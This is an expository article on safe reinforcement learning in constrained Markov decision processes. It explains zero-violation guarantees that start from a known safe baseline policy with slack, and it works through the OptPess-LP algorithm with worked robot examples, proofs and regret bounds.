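# Reinforcement learning without constraint violations, starting from a known safe policy

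## The learning problem and what "no violation" promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, or learner, observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many attempts it learns which behaviour earns the most reward. Its errors are harmless in a simulator but can do harm on a road or in a hospital ward, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for learners that stay within a safety limit while learning.

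One approach starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) already known to stay within the limit with room to spare. The learner falls back on this baseline policy whenever it has too little information to risk another. The usual setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit.

### The model

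Suppose a delivery robot in an office building makes K = 1,000 rounds, each an episode of H = 10 steps. It has S = 20 possible positions and A = 2 actions. The choice of action matters only at the depot, where one action leads through a busy lobby and the other through a service corridor. The cost is the number of collisions. The chance of bumping into somebody is 5% at each lobby step and 1% at each corridor step, so a lobby round has 0.5 expected collisions and a corridor round has 0.1. A lobby round earns 8 points on average and a corridor round earns 4. The building manager tolerates up to 0.2 expected collisions per round, which is the threshold τ. The robot is given τ, but not the collision rates, the rewards or the positions its moves lead to.

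In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the learner fixes a policy πₖ at the start of each episode k. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The learner runs πₖ for H steps, observes noisy rewards and costs, and uses them to choose the next policy. R(π) is the expected total reward of one episode under π, also called the policy's value, and C(π) is the expected total cost. Both expectations average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The best permitted policy, π⋆, maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ. Some papers flip the sign and, equivalently, require a "utility" to stay above a threshold. A requirement that the learner's return stay above a level set relative to a baseline's return also fits the CMDP form.

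A policy's occupancy measure makes these quantities easy to handle. It lists, for each step h, the probability q_h(s, a) that the policy is in state s and takes action a. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the short proof that expected cost is linear in it:

C(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) · c_h(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions,

where c_h(s, a) is the mean cost of that action in that state. The same holds for reward. Suppose the robot picks the lobby with probability p. Each lobby step then has weight p and each corridor step 1 − p, so C = 10 × (0.05p + 0.01(1 − p)) = 0.1 + 0.4p, while R = 4 + 4p. The threshold of 0.2 allows p up to one quarter, and π⋆ therefore takes the lobby a quarter of the time and earns 5 points. Neither route on its own does as well within the limit. In an ordinary decision process some deterministic policy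 is always optimal; under a constraint, as Efroni and colleagues stress, the best policy may have to randomise.

Regret measures what learning costs in reward:

Regret(K) = Σₖ (R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)).

A robot that never leaves the corridor is safe but loses one point per round, 1,000 points in all. Its regret is linear in K because it never improves. Designers want regret that grows more slowly than K, typically like √K, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner with a safe baseline can stay safe just by following it, so the difficulty is in reducing losses while staying safe.

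The learner estimates the environment from data and keeps a confidence set of every environment the data have not ruled out. Liu and colleagues allow each estimated mean cost an error of √(Z/N), where N is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that step, and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ). The designer chooses δ, which caps the probability that the confidence bounds ever fail. With δ = 0.05, the robot's Z is about 21.7. After 100 visits to one spot in the lobby, the allowed error is still 0.47, so a robot that bumped into somebody on 6 of those visits must allow for a collision rate above one half. This much caution slows learning, though reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the allowed error by only about 10%.

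### What the zero-violation guarantee leaves open

The formal guarantee of Liu and colleagues reads:

P( C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every k" are inside the probability, so the guarantee applies to the whole learning run. If each round separately had a 95% chance of respecting the limit, about 50 of the robot's 1,000 rounds could break it. Under the joint guarantee, at least 95% of complete learning runs have no violations, and the guarantee does not cover the rest. Zuo and Stradi (2026) call this requirement "hard constraints" in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. The guarantee applies to whole runs because it relies on the confidence set. A learner that plays only policies whose cost stays within τ in every environment in the set cannot break the limit while the true environment is in the set.

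The theorem also requires the costs to come from one fixed distribution, although Zuo and Stradi let the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. If the lobby fills up in December, the cost distribution changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

Even when the guarantee holds, a single run can exceed τ, because C(π) is an average over the runs a policy could produce. Suppose the robot plays π⋆ in every round. Its expected cost is exactly 0.2, so there are no constraint violations under the theorem's definition. If collisions at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, in a lobby round and 9.6% in a corridor round, which averages to 17% over the mix of routes. One collision is five times the threshold, so roughly 170 of the 1,000 rounds have a realised cost above τ, and the expected total is about 200 collisions.

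The average also does not distinguish mild from severe outcomes. A policy that bumps one person every fifth round and a policy that hits ten people every fiftieth round both have C(π) = 0.2.

Researchers use expected cost anyway, largely for convenience. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes its popularity to the fact that it has the same structure as the value function for reward, so the same tools apply to both. Among stricter versions, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes probabilistic constraints, which cap the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a limit on realised total cost that must hold with probability one.

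A limit on the average number of collisions can also enforce a limit on their probability. Suppose the manager wants at most a fraction ε of rounds to include any collision. The expected number of collisions in a round is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so setting τ = ε suffices. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost function for unsafe states and shows that the implication is exact without discounting (giving later steps less weight). The converse does not hold, so translating the demand this way is safe but can be very conservative. The policy that hits ten people in one round out of fifty has an unsafe round only 2% of the time, yet with τ = 0.02 its expected cost is ten times the limit.

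Randomisation also narrows what the guarantee covers. In the algorithm that Zuo and Stradi analyse, the learner flips a weighted coin before each episode and then follows either the baseline or a candidate policy to the end. The guarantee applies only to the mixture of the two. The candidate may therefore break the limit on its own, even though the learner runs it for whole episodes and collects data from it. π⋆ also randomises in the robot example. Once the coin comes up "lobby", people in the lobby face 0.5 expected collisions, two and a half times the threshold.

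### Four promises that go by similar names

Papers on safe learning use "low violation", "bounded violation" and "zero violation" for guarantees that differ considerably in strength. In the table, [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise.

| Promise | What must hold |
| --- | --- |
| Slowly growing violation | Σₖ [C(πₖ) − τ]₊ grows more slowly than K |
| Violation with offsetting | Σₖ (C(πₖ) − τ) stays at or below zero, or below a constant |
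| Safety in every episode | C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k |
| Safety at every step | The mean cost of every action taken is within a per-step limit |

Offsetting is the easiest to misread. Suppose the robot takes the lobby in its first round, the corridor in the next three, and then plays π⋆.

| Round | Route | Expected collisions | Excess over τ = 0.2 | Reward lost against π⋆ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
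| 1 | Lobby | 0.5 | +0.3 | −3 |
| 2 | Corridor | 0.1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| 3 | Corridor | 0.1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| 4 | Corridor | 0.1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| 5 | Lobby with probability ¼ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are zero, so the robot has a perfect record on safety and reward by the offsetting measure, even though its first round carried two and a half times the permitted risk. If the five rounds repeat forever, the signed excess never rises above 0.3, but the sum of the positive parts grows linearly, by 0.3 every five rounds.

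This happens in practice. Many algorithms penalise cost with a weight that they raise after a violation and lower after a safe episode. The weight overshoots in both directions, so the policy swings between too risky and too cautious. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do not call such behaviour safe. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, simulated it in a small random CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps and a reward that conflicts with the constraint. The standard algorithm with this kind of weight kept crossing the limit throughout the run, while a version with regularisation, a penalty that damps the swings, settled down.

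Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on the harm. It suits a yearly energy budget, where low use in one week makes up for high use in another. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give automated anaesthesia as a case where offsetting is unacceptable, because a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage. Liu and colleagues also offer an offsetting guarantee, for a learner that has no known safe policy. They call it "bounded constraint violation", which a reader could easily mistake for a stronger guarantee.

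A bound on the sum of only the positive parts does not let safe episodes cancel out violations. Efroni and colleagues prove such a bound, of order √K, for their algorithms based on linear programming, but only a signed bound for their Lagrangian ones. Müller and colleagues translate bounds on the positive parts into counts of episodes. If the total is at most K^a, then at most K^a/ε episodes exceed the limit by ε or more. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 and a total of √K, a million episodes include at most 10,000 such violations, or 1%. The 2024 algorithm's bound is of order K^0.93, which allows 3.8 million violations in a million episodes and so guarantees nothing at that scale, though the algorithm did far better than this in simulation. Zuo and colleagues have since reduced the total to nearly a constant, but with reward regret of order K^(5/6).

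Safety in every episode makes each positive part zero, so it implies both weaker promises. It also means that no episode's loss can be negative and offset a positive loss elsewhere in the regret, because no safe policy earns more than π⋆. Müller and colleagues observe that exploring an unknown CMDP without violations is impossible unless one makes a further assumption, and the usual one is that a safe policy is known.

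The per-episode rule has a narrower practical advantage over offsetting than the names suggest. A robot that takes the lobby every fourth round on a fixed timetable breaks the per-episode limit 250 times in 1,000 rounds, while one that takes it with a one-in-four chance each round never breaks the limit. Both make about 250 trips through the lobby and cause about 200 collisions. The per-episode rule excludes a learner that spends its first months over the limit and makes up for them later, or one that schedules the extra risk for particular rounds.

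Safety at every step also removes offsetting within the episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that under an episode limit, a low-cost step can offset a high-cost one. If the robot's episode limit of 0.2 is spread evenly over ten steps, the limit is 0.02 per step. The lobby, at 0.05, is then never allowed, and the best policy earns 4 points instead of the 5 possible under the episode limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe only if its own mean cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to still offers a safe action. A harmless door that opens only onto the lobby is therefore unsafe. The limit still applies to the mean cost, so the corridor robot still hits somebody in 9.6% of its rounds.

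Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, consider the per-step rule too strict for some uses. For example, a drone can briefly use a lot of power as long as its battery doesn't run out. They also show that the per-step rule is a special case of the episode limit, with a cost of 1 for every forbidden state or action, 0 for everything else, and a threshold of zero. This reduction is of little help to a learner that needs a baseline with an expected cost below the threshold, because even a baseline that never violates the rule has an expected cost of exactly zero.

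## Why a known policy with slack is needed

A learner has to act in its first episode before it has any data, so only prior knowledge can keep that episode safe.

### Two worlds the learner cannot tell apart

An example problem has one step, two actions and a threshold of τ = 0.4. In world 1 the first action has cost 0 and the second has cost 1, and in world 2 the costs are swapped. The learner knows all of this except which world it is in. Its first policy plays the first action with some probability p.

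| | Expected cost of the first policy | Values of p within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World 1: costs (0, 1) | 1 − p | 0.6 or more |
| World 2: costs (1, 0) | p | 0.4 or less |

No p satisfies both rows, so every p breaks the limit in at least one world. Even if the learner draws p at random, its first episode violates the limit with probability at least one half in one of the two worlds. No learner can therefore guarantee zero violation with a failure probability δ below one half.

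Each world contains a policy with zero cost, and the learner knows this but doesn't know which policy it is. With p = 0.5, for example, the first episode exceeds the limit by only 0.1, and the learner then learns which world it is in from the cost it observes. But a zero-violation guarantee does not allow even one such episode.

The example requires a threshold τ below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, choosing each action with equal probability would be safe in both worlds, so the learner would in effect have a known safe policy. With more actions, the threshold must be higher for such a policy to exist. If exactly one of A actions has cost 0 and the rest have cost 1, the best worst-case policy picks uniformly and has an expected cost of 1 − 1/A. With ten actions, no policy is guaranteed to be safe at the start if the threshold is below 0.9.

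### A baseline exactly on the limit

Now give the learner a baseline that costs exactly 0.4, so its slack is zero. The first episode is safe. Suppose there is also an untried action that earns half a point more than the baseline and costs either 0 or 1. If the learner tries it with probability γ, the expected cost may be as high as

0.4 · (1 − γ) + 1 · γ = 0.4 + 0.6γ,

which is over the limit for any γ above zero. Playing the baseline yields no data about the other action, so the learner repeats the baseline forever. If the untried action is in fact free, that loses 500 points over 1,000 episodes.

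Allowing the learner to fail with probability δ helps very little. The world where the untried action has cost 0 and the world where it has cost 1 produce the same data until the learner first puts some weight on that action, so the probability that it ever does so is the same in both. In the world with cost 1, this step is a violation, so its probability can be at most δ. The learner therefore also stays at the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ in the world with cost 0.

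Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, prove a general version for problems in which a learner and a random environment take turns along the branches of a tree. Any algorithm that respects the limit in every round with high probability in general has regret that grows linearly. In their slides, they link this result to the case where the known strategy lies exactly on the limit, and show that regret of order √K becomes possible once the strategy has slack. Slack matters because the limit applies to every episode. They also show that if total violation may instead grow like √K, the known strategy's slack no longer affects the regret.

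A learner can sometimes make progress from a baseline with zero slack. The delivery robot's best permitted policy, for example, uses both routes and has no slack. With that policy as its baseline, the robot would collect data on both routes. After enough rounds, it could establish that using only the corridor has a cost below 0.2, which would give it a policy with slack. The learner in the one-step example cannot do this because its baseline never takes a lower-cost action.

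### How slack pays for exploration

Lower the baseline's cost to c₀ = 0.2 and keep τ = 0.4, so that the slack ξ is 0.2. The untried action may still cost up to 1. Trying it with probability γ now costs at most 0.2 · (1 − γ) + γ, which stays within 0.4 as long as γ is at most 0.25. More generally, if w is the highest cost that the data leave open for the candidate, and w is above τ, the learner may try it with probability

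γ = (τ − c₀) / (w − c₀) = ξ / (w − c₀).

Zuo and Stradi write the same rule as the probability of playing the baseline, (w − τ)/(w − c₀). With several limits, they compute this probability for each limit the candidate might break and use the largest.

The limit applies to each episode's expected cost separately, so exploring in one episode does not reduce the allowance for the next. At γ = 0.25, the learner tries the action about once in four episodes. If costs are noisy, w falls gradually as the learner collects data. At w = 0.6 the learner may try the action half the time, and at w = 0.4 it can stop using the baseline. If the action's true expected cost is 0.7, a valid w never falls below 0.7 and γ never rises above 40%. The action may still be worth playing at that rate, as the lobby is for the robot.

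Adding this baseline also fixes the two-world example. The learner can play the baseline and each of the two uncertain actions with probability one third. Exactly one of the uncertain actions costs 1, so the expected cost is (0.2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.4 in either world. The learner can explore in two thirds of its episodes, well above the 25% from the general rule, because the two uncertain actions don't both cost 1 in either world.

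Zuo and Stradi use a similar pair of worlds to show how little exploration a small slack permits. They compare the baseline's slack ξ with the Slater margin ρ, the largest slack that any policy in the environment attains. In their construction, a policy that is safe in both worlds can give the two better actions a combined probability of at most a constant times ξ/ρ. Even if a policy with large slack exists, the baseline's slack limits exploration until the learner has identified that policy.

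### Mixing policies over many steps

The same rule works in longer episodes if the learner flips its coin once, at the start, to choose between the candidate and the baseline. If q¹ and q⁰ are their occupancy measures, the mixture visits each state and action at each step with probability γq¹ + (1 − γ)q⁰. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture costs

γ · C(candidate) + (1 − γ) · c₀,

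exactly as in the one-step case. This holds whatever the transition probabilities are. The learner therefore doesn't need to know them to flip the coin safely, although it does need a valid upper bound w on the candidate's cost.

Each of the robot's rounds has ten steps with at most one collision per step, so w starts at 10. Its corridor baseline averages 0.1 collisions per round and the threshold is 0.2, which gives γ = 0.1/9.9, or about 1%. If w never improved, the robot would make about ten lobby trips in 1,000 rounds. If the building manager could vouch that a lobby round averages no more than 0.5 collisions, γ would be 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and the robot could use its best permitted policy from the first round. Most of the initial caution comes from how bad an unfamiliar policy might be over a whole episode.

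The robot has to remember the result of the coin flip, so the mixture is not a Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current state and step alone. Planning methods usually search over Markov policies. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state gives a Markov policy, but it can be unsafe even when both original policies are safe.

Suppose a different building has a junction where turning left is harmless and turning right always causes one collision. The baseline heads for the junction in 90% of rounds and always turns left there. The candidate heads for it in 10% of rounds and always turns right. Their expected costs are 0 and 0.1, and flipping a fair coin before each round to choose between them gives 0.05. If the robot instead averages their action probabilities at every step, it reaches the junction in half of all rounds and turns right in half of those.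 Its expected cost is then 0.25, which exceeds the limit of 0.2 even though both original policies are within it.

The correct construction weights each policy by how often it reaches the state. With q as the mixture's occupancy measure, the Markov policy at step h is

π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b),

where b runs over all actions in state s. At the junction, the mixture arrives in half of all rounds and turns right in 5%, so the new policy turns right with probability 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same as for the coin flip. In states that the mixture never reaches, any choice will do.

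Induction shows why this works in general. Both versions start from the same distribution over states. If each state has the same probability under both versions at step h, the formula ensures that each state–action pair does too, and the environment then moves both versions to the same state distribution at step h + 1. Liu and colleagues credit the result to Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained Markov decision processes.

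Unlike the coin flip, the Markov version requires visit probabilities, which depend on the environment's transition probabilities. If a learner computes the visit probabilities from an estimated model, the Markov policy matches the coin flip exactly in that model but only approximately in the real environment. Zuo and Stradi's learner avoids this error by actually flipping the coin. Liu and colleagues use the Markov version only in their proof, inside the estimated model, to show that their planner always has a good enough policy to choose from.

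Their algorithm and the one in *DOPE* (2021) use the slack without a coin flip. Both play the baseline at first, because the error allowances are initially so wide that every policy may fail a cautious cost test. Liu and colleagues end this stretch when a cautious estimate of the baseline's cost drops below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. With zero slack, the midpoint equals c₀. An estimate that does not understate the baseline's cost can never drop below c₀, so the learner is again stuck with the baseline.

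### Three assumptions in one

"A safe baseline is available" can mean up to three things: a strictly feasible policy exists, the learner knows which policy it is, and the learner knows that policy's cost. Each row of the table adds to the assumptions in the row above.

| What the learner knows | Can it avoid all violations? | Can its regret also grow more slowly than K? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some strictly feasible policy exists | Not in general | Yes, if it may break the limit for a while |
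| Which policy it is | Yes, by repeating it | Yes, after measuring its cost |
| An upper bound on its cost, below τ | Yes | Yes, and it can mix in other policies from the first episode |

Slater's condition, a term from optimisation theory, is the assumption that some policy is strictly feasible, with a cost below the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this assumption from the learner knowing such a policy, and from the weaker assumption that some policy merely meets the limit. Under the weaker assumption, the paper's algorithm keeps the sum of positive violations growing more slowly than the number of episodes. Under Slater's condition, the sum stays below a constant, because the learner needs only a fixed number of episodes to find a strictly feasible policy. Liu and colleagues also consider the case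 where a strictly feasible policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, and they tell the learner that policy's cost. Knowing the cost cannot make the first episode safe, since in the two-world example the learner knew that a policy with a cost of 0 existed and this did not help.

A learner that knows a strictly feasible policy but not its cost can measure the cost by running the policy. Liu and colleagues stop measuring once the measured slack is at least three times the allowed measurement error, then use the measured cost plus that error as an upper bound on the true cost. With high probability, this bound is valid and leaves at least half of the true slack.

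Measuring is safe but can be slow. In the one-step example with c₀ = 0.2 and τ = 0.4, a run of 10,000 episodes and a 5% failure probability for the measurement, the rule stops measuring after about 2,900 episodes if the measured cost is close to the true one. Halving the slack quadruples this to about 11,600 episodes, which is longer than the whole run. With zero slack, the learner will almost certainly keep measuring until the run ends, staying within the limit but never improving.

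The baseline's cost need not be known exactly. Stradi and colleagues assume an exact value, but Liu and colleagues prove that their safety guarantee needs only an upper bound, and Zuo and Stradi also start from a bound. A loose bound slows exploration. If the baseline costs 0.2 but the learner knows only that it costs at most 0.3, the usable slack halves from 0.2 to 0.1. The probability with which the learner may try an action that could cost 1 then falls from 25% to about 14% (0.1/0.7).

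Sometimes all three pieces of knowledge are available at once. Stradi and colleagues argue that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For example, if a robot parked in its depot never hits anyone, the manager can identify staying parked as a safe policy and know that its cost is zero without running any rounds.

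## The basic algorithm with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs

OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is the simplest complete method for exploring from a baseline with slack when the learner knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities. The name stands for optimism, pessimism and linear programming. Before each episode, the learner raises its estimate of every action's cost, and raises its estimate of every action's reward by even more. It then plays the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that still look safe. Until the cost estimates are accurate enough for this, it plays the baseline.

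### One episode, step by step

The learner first uses its records of earlier episodes to count the N visits to each state s and action a at step h. It averages the costs and rewards observed on those visits to get ĉ and r̂, and estimates the transition probability P̂(s′ | s, a) as the share of those visits that led to next state s′. All these estimates have the same error allowance β = √(Z/N) from the first section, where N is set to 1 if there were no visits.

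The quantity Z makes the allowance wide enough for the whole run. An average of N observations errs by more than β with probability about exp(−Z) = δ/(16S²AHK). There are about S²AHK combinations of estimate and sample size, so the probability that any of these averages errs by more than β is below δ.

The pessimistic cost estimate is

c⁺ = ĉ + (1 + SH)β.

One β covers the error in the mean cost. The remaining SHβ covers errors in predicting where the action leads, because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β and the rest of the episode costs at most H. For the delivery robot, 1 + SH is 201. After 100 visits to a spot in the lobby, β is 0.47, so the robot adds about 94 collisions to the estimated cost of a single step there, although a whole round can have at most ten. Capping c⁺ at H would preserve the safety guarantee, but the published formula has no cap.

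The optimistic reward estimate uses a larger multiple of the same allowance:

r⁺ = r̂ + (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/ξ)β.

The extra factor, 1 + 4H/ξ, compensates for the policies that pessimism about costs rules out. It is 401 for the robot, whose slack is 0.1.

Write C⁺(π) and R⁺(π) for a policy's total cost and reward when the learner computes them from c⁺, r⁺ and the estimated transitions P̂. The switching test compares the baseline π⁰ with the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold. The learner plays the baseline if

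C⁺(π⁰) ≥ (τ + c₀)/2,

which is 0.15 for the robot. Otherwise it solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the occupancy measure's entries q_h(s, a):

- maximise Σ q_h(s, a) · r⁺_h(s, a), over all steps, states and actions
- subject to Σ q_h(s, a) · c⁺_h(s, a) ≤ τ
- Σ_a q₁(s, a) = the known probability of starting in s
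- Σ_a q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · q_h(s, a)
- q_h(s, a) ≥ 0

The two equalities keep q consistent with the estimated model by requiring the probability of being in a state to match the probability of arriving there. Dividing each q_h(s, a) by the total for its state turns the solution into a policy. The robot's program has 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 unknowns, which an ordinary solver handles quickly. But the size grows with the number of states, and Kitamura and colleagues call such programs impractical for large problems.

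The whole algorithm is short:

```
Input: K, δ, τ, baseline π⁰ and its cost c₀ (ξ = τ − c₀)

For each episode k = 1, ..., K:
    Compute ĉ, r̂, P̂ and β from all earlier episodes
    c⁺ = ĉ + (1 + SH) β
    r⁺ = r̂ + (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/ξ) β
    If C⁺(π⁰) ≥ (τ + c₀)/2:
        πₖ = π⁰
    Else:
        πₖ = the policy with the highest R⁺(π)
             among those with C⁺(π) ≤ τ
    Play πₖ for H steps and record states, actions, rewards, costs
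```

### Why every policy it plays is safe

The safety proof rests on one claim. If every estimate is within its allowance, then C(π) ≤ C⁺(π) for every policy π.

To prove it, work backwards from the end of the episode. Let V_h(s) be the policy's true expected cost from step h onwards when it is in state s, and let V⁺_h(s) be the same quantity under c⁺ and P̂. After the last step both are zero. Now suppose that V⁺ is at least V in every state at step h + 1. For any action a in any state s at step h,

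c⁺ + Σ P̂(s′) · V⁺_{h+1}(s′)
≥ c⁺ + Σ P̂(s′) · V_{h+1}(s′)
≥ (c + SHβ) + (Σ P(s′) · V_{h+1}(s′) − SHβ)
= c + Σ P(s′) · V_{h+1}(s′).

The first inequality follows from the assumption about step h + 1. The second holds because the extra cost in c⁺ covers the error in P̂. Since ĉ understates the true mean cost c by at most β, c⁺ is at least c + SHβ. Replacing P̂ with the true P changes each of the S probabilities by at most β, and each multiplies a future cost of at most H, so the sum changes by at most SHβ. Averaging over the policy's actions then gives V⁺_h(s) ≥ V_h(s). Repeating the argument back to the first step proves the claim.

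Any policy that the linear program returns has C⁺(π) ≤ τ, so its true cost is also at most τ if every estimate stays within its allowance. The baseline may fail this test early on, but it is known in advance to be safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within its allowance throughout the run, and in that case no episode breaks the limit.

The claim covers all policies at once, which matters because the learner picks its policy after looking at the data. A confidence interval built for one policy would not remain valid if the learner searched for the policy with the most favorable estimates.

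The safety proof does not use rewards, so even a huge overestimate of reward cannot make the learner choose an unsafe policy. Liu and colleagues can therefore make the reward bonus as large as the regret analysis requires.

### How baseline episodes end the warm-up

During the warm-up, the initial stretch of baseline episodes, the robot stays in the corridor and learns nothing about the lobby. The warm-up can still end, because the switching test depends only on the baseline's own cost. C⁺(π⁰) adds up the bonuses along the routes that the baseline takes, and baseline episodes provide data on those routes.

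Places that the baseline rarely visits do not hold up the test for long. If the baseline reaches some state and action in a fraction q of episodes, the learner has about qk visits after k episodes. The contribution of that pair to the total allowance is its visit probability times β:

q · √(Z/(qk)) = √(qZ/k).

This shrinks as k grows, and it is smaller for rarer pairs because the baseline rarely visits them, so their wide allowances have little weight.

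Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the number of baseline episodes, K′. Whenever the test selects the baseline, C⁺(π⁰) is at least (τ + c₀)/2 although the true cost is c₀, so the estimate is too high by at least ξ/2. Over K′ such episodes the overestimates add up to at least K′ξ/2. Because the allowances shrink with each visit, however, the sum grows only like H²√(S³AK′), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K′. A quantity proportional to K′ cannot stay below one proportional to √K′ forever. For a slack of at most 1, this gives

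K′ ≤ order of H⁴S³A/ξ²,

again up to logarithmic factors. The learner repeats the test before every episode and may return to the baseline if new data raise C⁺(π⁰). The bound counts those later episodes too.

When the test first selects the linear program, the lobby is still unexplored, but the baseline's pessimistic cost is now below the midpoint and therefore at least ξ/2 below τ. This margin lets the program choose a policy that takes the lobby with a small probability, so the robot begins to collect data there. If the test switched at τ instead of the midpoint, the program would still have a solution, but it might allow almost no deviation from the baseline.

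The constants make the warm-up extremely long. Even if the robot is in the same corridor position at a given step of every round, its ten bonuses add up to 2,010β, and the test requires that sum to fall below about 0.05, which takes more than 35 billion rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds the robot never leaves the corridor, so it is safe but learns nothing useful. *DOPE* reports that an implementation of OptPess-LP also chose the baseline for long sequences of episodes, and that its regret kept growing linearly over a large number of samples.

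### Why the ordinary reward bonus is too small

In reinforcement learning without a constraint, the usual reward bonus is just large enough to cover estimation error, so the optimistic value of the best policy, R⁺(π⋆), is at least as high as its true value, R(π⋆). The learner plays the policy with the highest optimistic value, so that value is also at least R(π⋆). The chosen policy is therefore close to optimal unless its true value is far below its optimistic value. The gap can be large only if the policy visits states and actions with large bonuses, and those visits shrink the bonuses.

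This argument fails with pessimistic costs, because π⋆ may violate the pessimistic constraint. If π⋆ is exactly on the limit, as it is for the robot, even a small overestimate of its cost excludes it. The program's solution is then one of the remaining policies, all of which may have optimistic values below R(π⋆).

An example with one state and one step shows the consequence. The threshold is again 0.4, and the baseline has a cost of 0.2. The learner has played the baseline and a second action so often that their allowances are negligible, but it has less data about a third action, which is the best. The estimated means happen to equal the true ones.

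| Action | Mean reward | Mean cost | Error allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| Familiar action | 0.9 | 0.4 | about 0 |
| Best action | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The best action is within the limit of 0.4, but its pessimistic cost is 0.45, so the learner can play it only by mixing it with the baseline. Mixing it with the familiar action would not help, because that action already costs 0.4. The mixing rule γ = ξ/(w − c₀) lets the learner play the best action with probability 0.2/(0.45 − 0.2) = 0.8. With an ordinary reward bonus of 0.05, this mixture has an optimistic value of 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84. The familiar action has a value of 0.9, so the learner plays it every time. It then collects no more data about the best action, and the allowance stays at 0.05. The learner loses 0.1 in every remaining episode, so its regret is linear even though its estimates are exactly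 right.

A reward bonus of 0.25 fixes the problem by raising the mixture's optimistic value to 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is higher than the familiar action's value. The learner then plays the mixture, and the allowance shrinks. Eventually the best action passes the cost test with almost none of the baseline mixed in.

The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose pessimism overstates the cost of π⋆ by e, so that C⁺(π⋆) is at most τ + e. After the warm-up, the baseline's pessimistic cost is below (τ + c₀)/2. A mixture that plays π⋆ with probability γ and the baseline otherwise has a pessimistic cost of at most

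γ(τ + e) + (1 − γ)(τ + c₀)/2.

This is within τ if γ = ξ/(ξ + 2e). In the estimated model some Markov policy has the same expected cost and reward as this mixture, so the linear program can choose it. Since the baseline's estimated reward is not negative, the mixture's optimistic value is at least γR⁺(π⋆). That value reaches R(π⋆) whenever

R⁺(π⋆) − R(π⋆) ≥ (2e/ξ) · R(π⋆).

The best policy earns at most H, so a surplus of 2eH/ξ is enough. The overstatement e is at most 2(1 + SH) times the expected sum of β along a trajectory of π⋆. Substituting this bound gives an extra reward bonus of 4H(1 + SH)/ξ per unit of β. Adding the 1 + SH required for ordinary optimism gives the published multiplier, (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/ξ).

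The policy that the program actually picks therefore has an optimistic value of at least R(π⋆) too.

The factor H in the bonus is a worst-case value. Mixing in the baseline loses only the difference between the rewards of π⋆ and the baseline. For the robot, that difference is one point (5 − 4), but the formula allows for a loss of ten. In the one-step example, the published rule gives a bonus of 21 × 0.05 = 1.05, about four times the 0.25 needed. Part of the surplus allows for remaining uncertainty about the baseline's own cost, and part allows for cost estimates that are already too high before the learner adds its bonus.

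Kitamura and colleagues use the same argument for one-step problems in which actions are vectors and the mean reward is a linear function of them. Their reward bonus also contains a multiple of 1/ξ. Their switching test is simpler, since the learner plays the baseline whenever the error allowance on the baseline's safety value exceeds ξ/2, regardless of the estimate. They prove that the number of rounds in which this happens grows only as a power of log K.

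### The published regret bound

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has no violations and its regret is at most of order

(H³/ξ) · √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / min(ξ, ξ²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The second term comes mainly from the warm-up. Each baseline episode loses at most H, and there are at most about H⁴S³A/ξ² of them when the slack is below 1. Their total loss does not grow with the length of the run, apart from logarithmic factors.

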